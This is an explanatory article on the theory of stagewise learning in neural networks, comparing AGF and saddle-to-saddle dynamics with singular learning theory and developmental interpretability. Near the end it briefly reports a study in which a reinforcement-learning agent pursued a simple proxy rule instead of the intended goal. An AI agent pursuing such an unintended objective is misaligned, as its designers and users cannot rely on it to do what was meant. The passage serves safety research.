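Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends AGF to any finite group and to sequences of k operations, such as a series of moves on a Rubik's cube. The network must predict the combined result. At each step of learning, it picks up an irreducible representation, which is a way of writing the operations as matrices that cannot be split into smaller ones. Irreducible representations generalize the frequencies in modular addition.

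In this setting one-hot inputs do give a partial order, because representations with smaller matrices have higher utility. For the six symmetries of a triangle, the network has a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional representation to learn. The quantity that sets the order favours the one-dimensional representation by a factor of 1.4 when k is 2 and 4 when k is 5. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the small difference at k = 2 is why earlier experiments, which combined only two operations, had trouble detecting the order. For modular addition with an odd number of hours, the tie remains because all the representations are the same size.

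Solving this task with two layers takes many neurons. For a clock with 10 hours, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues needs 30 hidden neurons to add two numbers and 480 to add five. They also designed recurrent networks whose width does not grow with the length of the sequence, and deeper networks whose width grows only in proportion to that length, but they did not prove that training finds these solutions. In one experiment, recurrent networks did learn the representations one at a time.

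### Which networks learn in stages

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that such different networks all produce staircases because a wide network contains narrower ones. Any point where a narrow network stops learning is also a stopping point for a wider network with the same design. Regions where the wide network behaves like a narrow one lie between these points. They are related to the invariant sets of *Stochastic Collapse*. Each drop in the loss then adds one or a few effective units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

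They found two causes for the gaps between drops. In linear networks, the gaps come from the data, because directions that are stronger in the data grow faster. In networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights, such as linear self-attention, they come from differences in the units' starting weights. Suppose two units grow as dv/dt = v², starting from 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second is at about 0.08, so an initial lead of about 10% has become twelvefold.

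Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions based on this distinction in simulations. Giving all modes equal strength removed every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Widening the linear network had little effect.

Large random starting weights generally prevent learning in stages, and networks with the tanh activation probably do not learn this way even from small weights. A network can learn in stages without starting close to a saddle. One linear network, which started with large weights that combined only a few directions, learned quickly at first and then went through plateaus. For one class of two-layer networks, the theory in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) recovers the order in which features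 are learned from a single matrix of data statistics, without following the training.

### Deeper networks

AGF applies only to two-layer networks, which Kunin and colleagues call its main limitation. The stopping points that Zhang and colleagues describe exist in networks of any depth, but their analysis of how a network moves between these points also covers only two-layer networks.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activations and a single output. Layer imbalance is only approximately conserved in these networks when the weights are near zero, but that is enough for the proof. If n layers start with small weights of scale ε, the plateau's length grows as log(1/ε) when n is two and as 1/ε^(n−2) when n is three or more. For ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6 for two layers,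 100 for three and 10,000 for four, up to constant factors. Adding layers with ordinary starting weights changes only the constants.

Their other result shows that a drop doesn't always correspond to one feature. When the target combines several features, the network learns a mixture of them all in the first drop, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. This happens because a smooth network is almost linear near zero, and with one output it can respond only to a single direction in the input. The result covers only the first drop, so later drops might still separate the features.

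In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, one singular value increasingly dominates the weights of the deeper layers. They conjecture that training then visits saddles of increasing rank. All of these theories leave out the noise of SGD. According to Corlouer and colleagues, that noise does not fundamentally alter the saddle-to-saddle pattern in deep linear networks.

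### Smooth loss curves and emergent abilities

The loss curves of large models often look smooth, and Kunin and colleagues accept that AGF may apply only in particular regimes. They also cite research suggesting that many small transitions could add up to neural scaling laws, the steady power-law declines in loss as models, data or training grow.

A linear network shows how this could work. Suppose its inputs are uncorrelated and its modes have strengths 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Mode n activates at a time proportional to n, and the remaining loss is then about 1/(2n), so doubling the training time halves the loss. The first drop removes more than half of the initial loss of 0.82. The tenth removes only 0.005, so the later steps merge into a curve on a graph.

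Martin and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer linear networks in which the number of modes grows with the size of the network. The separate jumps become a continuous process in which the network learns the strongest modes first and the weakest last. Saddle-to-saddle learning can therefore produce a smooth loss curve, but lazy learning does too, so a smooth curve is hardly evidence of saddle-to-saddle learning.

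The same mechanism might produce emergent abilities. If a task depends on one feature, performance on it could jump when that feature activates, even while the total loss falls smoothly. This would explain a sudden change during a single training run, but many reports of emergence compare finished models of different sizes, and AGF makes no direct prediction about those.

Rawal and DeWeese point out that if the compute budget runs out during a plateau, the final model lacks any feature it would have learned afterward. Zhang and colleagues found that extra attention heads shorten plateaus. A larger model might therefore get past a plateau within the budget when a smaller one does not, and the ability it then learns would seem to appear at a certain size. Neither paper tests this in a language model. Testing it would require identifying the feature behind an ability and predicting when it activates,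 which AGF can currently do only for two-layer networks on tasks whose structure the researchers already know.

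## Comparison with developmental interpretability and singular learning theory

AGF works from a network's data, architecture and starting weights. Researchers in developmental interpretability instead measure toy models and language models during training and look for stages in the measurements. The programme grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks. Much of the work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation.

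The mathematics comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function. Jesse Hoogland, who now works at Timaeus, argued in *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits. He expected a useful theory to build on SLT. Kunin also moved away from the classical approach, but by studying the path the weights take during training.

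### Training as Bayesian learning

The path of a real optimiser is hard to analyse in a large network, so researchers in developmental interpretability replace the optimiser with an idealised Bayesian learner. They use SLT to predict how that learner would develop, and test the predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*.

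A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In simple statistical models, the posterior narrows steadily around one best setting, but in a neural network it can jump from one region of weight space to another at a particular number of samples.

Whether it jumps depends on the loss in each region and on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches 0, so a solution with a smaller λ takes up more room. An ordinary model with two weights has λ = 1. The network f(x) = a·w·x also has two weights, but its λ is ½ because the loss stays the same along a curve of solutions.

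Watanabe's formula combines the two quantities into a free energy. For n samples and an average loss of L per sample, it is approximately

F = nL + λ·log n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Suppose one solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 20.

| Samples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
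|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 188 |
| 2,326 | 271 | 271 |
| 5,000 | 543 | 420 |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 15·log n, at about 2,300 samples. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from about 80 to 1 in favour of the simple solution a hundred samples before the crossing to about 80 to 1 against it a hundred samples after. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one for the initial probabilities, which can move the crossing. If these terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the crossing would shift by about 230 samples.

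### Samples versus training time

This Bayesian calculation does not depend on the length of training or the starting weights, and its transitions happen as the learner sees more data. In AGF, the transitions are drops in the loss that happen as training continues on a fixed dataset, and their timing depends on the starting weights.

The two theories also describe different kinds of points in the loss landscape. Watanabe's formula applies around a local minimum, whereas AGF's plateaus occur near saddle points. Every neighbourhood of a saddle contains weights with lower loss, and a Bayesian learner would shift its probability to them as data arrived. The plateau exists only because gradient flow moves slowly there.

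λ also does not measure the imbalance between layers. The settings a = w = 1 and a = 10, w = 0.1 lie on the same curve of solutions and both have λ = ½, but the network learns much faster under gradient flow at the second setting.

The theories can still predict the same order of learning. In a linear network with modes of strength 1 and 0.5, learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2. If learning either mode raises λ by 5, Watanabe's formula gives thresholds of about 36 and 215 samples, although it is only a heuristic here because the partly trained network sits at a saddle. Under gradient flow, modes that start at 0.001 reach half their final strength after 3.5 and 6.2 units of time. Starting them at 0.000001 roughly doubles both times but does not change the sample thresholds.

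Symmetry creates degenerate regions that matter in both theories, for different reasons. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A Bayesian learner gives such a region extra probability because of its volume. In *Stochastic Collapse*, SGD is drawn towards invariant sets because its noise fades as the weights approach them, an argument that does not depend on volume.

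This difference can change what a network learns. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot on deep linear networks. SGD noise does not make these networks jump from a solution with fewer modes to one with more, but the uniform noise of an idealised Bayesian sampler sometimes does.

### When the two accounts should agree

In 2023, Zhongtian Chen, Daniel Murfet and co-authors compared the two kinds of transition directly. (This is not the Chen who led *Stochastic Collapse*.) They studied a toy network that compresses several features into two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a polygon. Their theory indicated that the λ of each polygon determines when the posterior moves from one to another as the number of samples grows. The same polygons appeared during ordinary SGD training, which tended to move from high loss and low complexity to low loss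 and high complexity.

That is good evidence that both kinds of learning can pass through the same solutions, but it does not show how to convert a number of samples into a number of training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) still describes the link between SLT and stages in SGD training, including in transformers, as a conjecture.

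According to Corlouer and colleagues, for SGD to approximate Bayesian inference, its noise would have to be Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point, and the loss could not be degenerate. Neural networks violate these conditions. For instance, SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

In their own model of deep linear networks, SGD partly agrees with a Bayesian posterior. If the labels contain random errors, the strength of each mode eventually fluctuates, approximately following a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. A Bayesian posterior has a similar form. Without label errors, SGD ends where gradient flow does. Both results describe where SGD settles after long training. A plateau is temporary, so neither result justifies using the posterior to predict how long a plateau will last.

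The noise may still be useful for spotting a transition. In a four-layer linear network, Corlouer and colleagues found that the noise along a mode peaked while the network was learning that mode, and their theory predicted the time of the peak.

### Stages measured in trained networks

The best-known developmental study of transformers, by Hoogland and co-authors, used λ to look for stages. They trained a small language model with two attention layers, and other transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. They estimated λ throughout training and divided each run at the points where the estimate levelled off.

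The language model went through five stages. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. In one stage, the estimated λ fell along with the loss. The worked example cannot explain this, because a solution with both lower loss and lower complexity has lower free energy at any sample size. The study shows that changes in λ coincide with changes inside the network, but it did not predict when those changes would occur.

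Lee and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, about how much one training example affects the network's performance on another. They measured this influence by the covariance between the losses on the two examples across the posterior. Near a transition, the posterior is split between an old solution and a new one. If a fraction π has moved to the new solution, the split adds

π(1 − π)·Δ₁·Δ₂

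to the covariance, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in average loss on the two examples. If both losses fall by 2, the extra term is 0.19 when 5% of the posterior has moved and 1 when half has. Influence should therefore often peak during a transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign.

Lee and colleagues looked for these effects in a two-layer linear network that learned about animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, giving more weight to the "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network had to separate mammals from birds, the same change made it worse on sparrows.

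They confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without particular examples. They also tried removing an example only during a short window of training, and the effect was largest when the window matched the predicted peak. In language models, the influence of structural tokens such as delimiters changed suddenly around known stages.

The retraining makes this stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. But it doesn't favour SLT over Kunin's account. Lee and colleagues also derived the influence in the linear network from the strengths of the modes it had learned, and the older theory of linear networks already describes how those strengths grow.

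Elliott and colleagues had to extend the theory to cover reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. They also reweighted past episodes, because an agent's experience depends on how it was behaving at the time. An episode counts twice as much if it is twice as likely under the policy being evaluated as under the policy that produced it.

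They trained an agent to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third phase, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicted.

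The second phase matters for safety because the agent followed a simple rule that often worked but was not the intended one. Elliott and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning need not produce the agent with the highest return, since training trades off performance against simplicity.

None of these experiments tests Kunin's predictions about timing. Researchers could test them by training the same small network on a fixed dataset, with initial weights at several scales, and recording the drops in loss and the estimated λ. AGF predicts that smaller initial weights will delay each drop by a calculable amount. Other runs could vary the amount of data. If the order of the stages changed with the amount of data and only their timing changed with the initial scale, both theories would be describing something real about the same network.

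### What learning mechanics offers interpretability

In the April 2026 paper that proposed learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues describe the developmental interpretability community as "seeking the same goal" with different tools. That goal is a fundamental theory of learning that could also give interpretability a rigorous foundation. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In this analogy, psychology corresponds to the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals.

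They want theory to explain how the mechanisms inside a network form, much as evolution explains the anatomy of organisms. A theory of training could also test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity and that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs. It could show when networks develop features like that.

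In the Imbue interview, Kunin says he expects theorists and interpretability researchers to benefit from each other's work. He credits interpretability researchers with putting data at the centre of their problems, and says theorists have sometimes left it until last because they were drawn to problems that suited their favourite mathematical tools. He plans to study algebraic tasks where the right features are known, and then next-token prediction on artificial sequences generated by a known process. He hopes what he learns will apply to tasks where nobody knows the features in advance.

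Kunin's theory might provide a second algorithm that reaches the same solution from the same data but is easier to interpret, which is a more modest aim than forecasting everything a network will learn. AGF already does something like this for two-layer networks, because each of its steps adds identifiable neurons.

Safety is one of three reasons Simon and colleagues give for the work, alongside scientific understanding and better engineering. They argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. Kunin contrasts training a network with building a bridge. Engineers design a bridge directly, but they design only the process that produces a network, so it is harder to tell how their choices will affect the result. He also wants ways to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, which he thinks would help with regulation and copyright disputes.

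Lee and colleagues are working on that problem, but "which data caused this?" is ambiguous. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and retrained from the question of how each example affected one particular trained model. The order of the data matters for the second question because later examples have more influence.

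Biderman and colleagues argue separately for studying training, because developers too often patch unwanted behaviour in a finished model without asking why it arose. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. One of their examples is a 2026 finding by Kangaslahti and co-authors that smooth loss curves can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which appear when researchers split the loss by type of example. This supports the idea that learning can happen in stages even when the loss curve is smooth, but it does not show that saddle points cause those stages.

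### The dispute over usefulness

The main complaint about learning mechanics is that it has done little for frontier language models. *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of the paper, argues that researchers have mainly used this kind of theory to explain known phenomena and to produce more theory. After speaking with deep learning engineers, the reviewer concluded that such theory had not been useful in practice for large language models.

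The reviewer makes one exception, for hyperparameter scaling techniques such as μP. These are rules for adjusting the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider, so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. But the reviewer thinks experiments or a simple toy model could have led to the same rules. μP also comes from the study of very wide networks, so its success is not evidence for AGF.

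Simon and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of individual parts can be useful sooner. Besides μP, they cite scaling laws, some data attribution methods, and optimisers motivated by theory. They also address the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it, answering that human oversight will still need a theory people can follow. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful the present work is.

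The criticism that Kunin's work explains things after the fact is partly fair. Interpretability researchers had found the wave-like features in modular addition before AGF explained them. But AGF and its extension to other mathematical groups also made new predictions about the order in which networks learn such features, though only for small networks on artificial tasks.

The review also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone of auditing one. That is a fair description of the theory so far for frontier models, but it is too strong for modular addition, where a neuron's starting weights can determine which frequency it learns.

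Within days, the reviewer published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the research behind μP, the reviewer accepted that this work had built on earlier results and that its predictions had held up in practice. But the reviewer still thought that a theory of why SGD generalises, or of which features a network learns, was far from established, and agreed with a commenter that μP itself has little bearing on safety.

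A defender of SLT disagreed with another commenter's suggestion that the theory had already explained why networks trained with SGD generalise. The defender replied that SLT shows that very large Bayesian models need not generalise poorly, but that SGD is not Bayesian learning. The defender expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to govern SGD runs to a significant degree, but says this has yet to be shown.

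A critic of SLT also argued that, even for a purely Bayesian learner, the terms that Watanabe's formula leaves out might outweigh λ·log n in very large networks at the sample sizes where generalisation begins. The defender replied that such approximations are common in physics and statistics and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic thought theorists could also check this by working out particular cases, and doubted that current experiments measure λ accurately.
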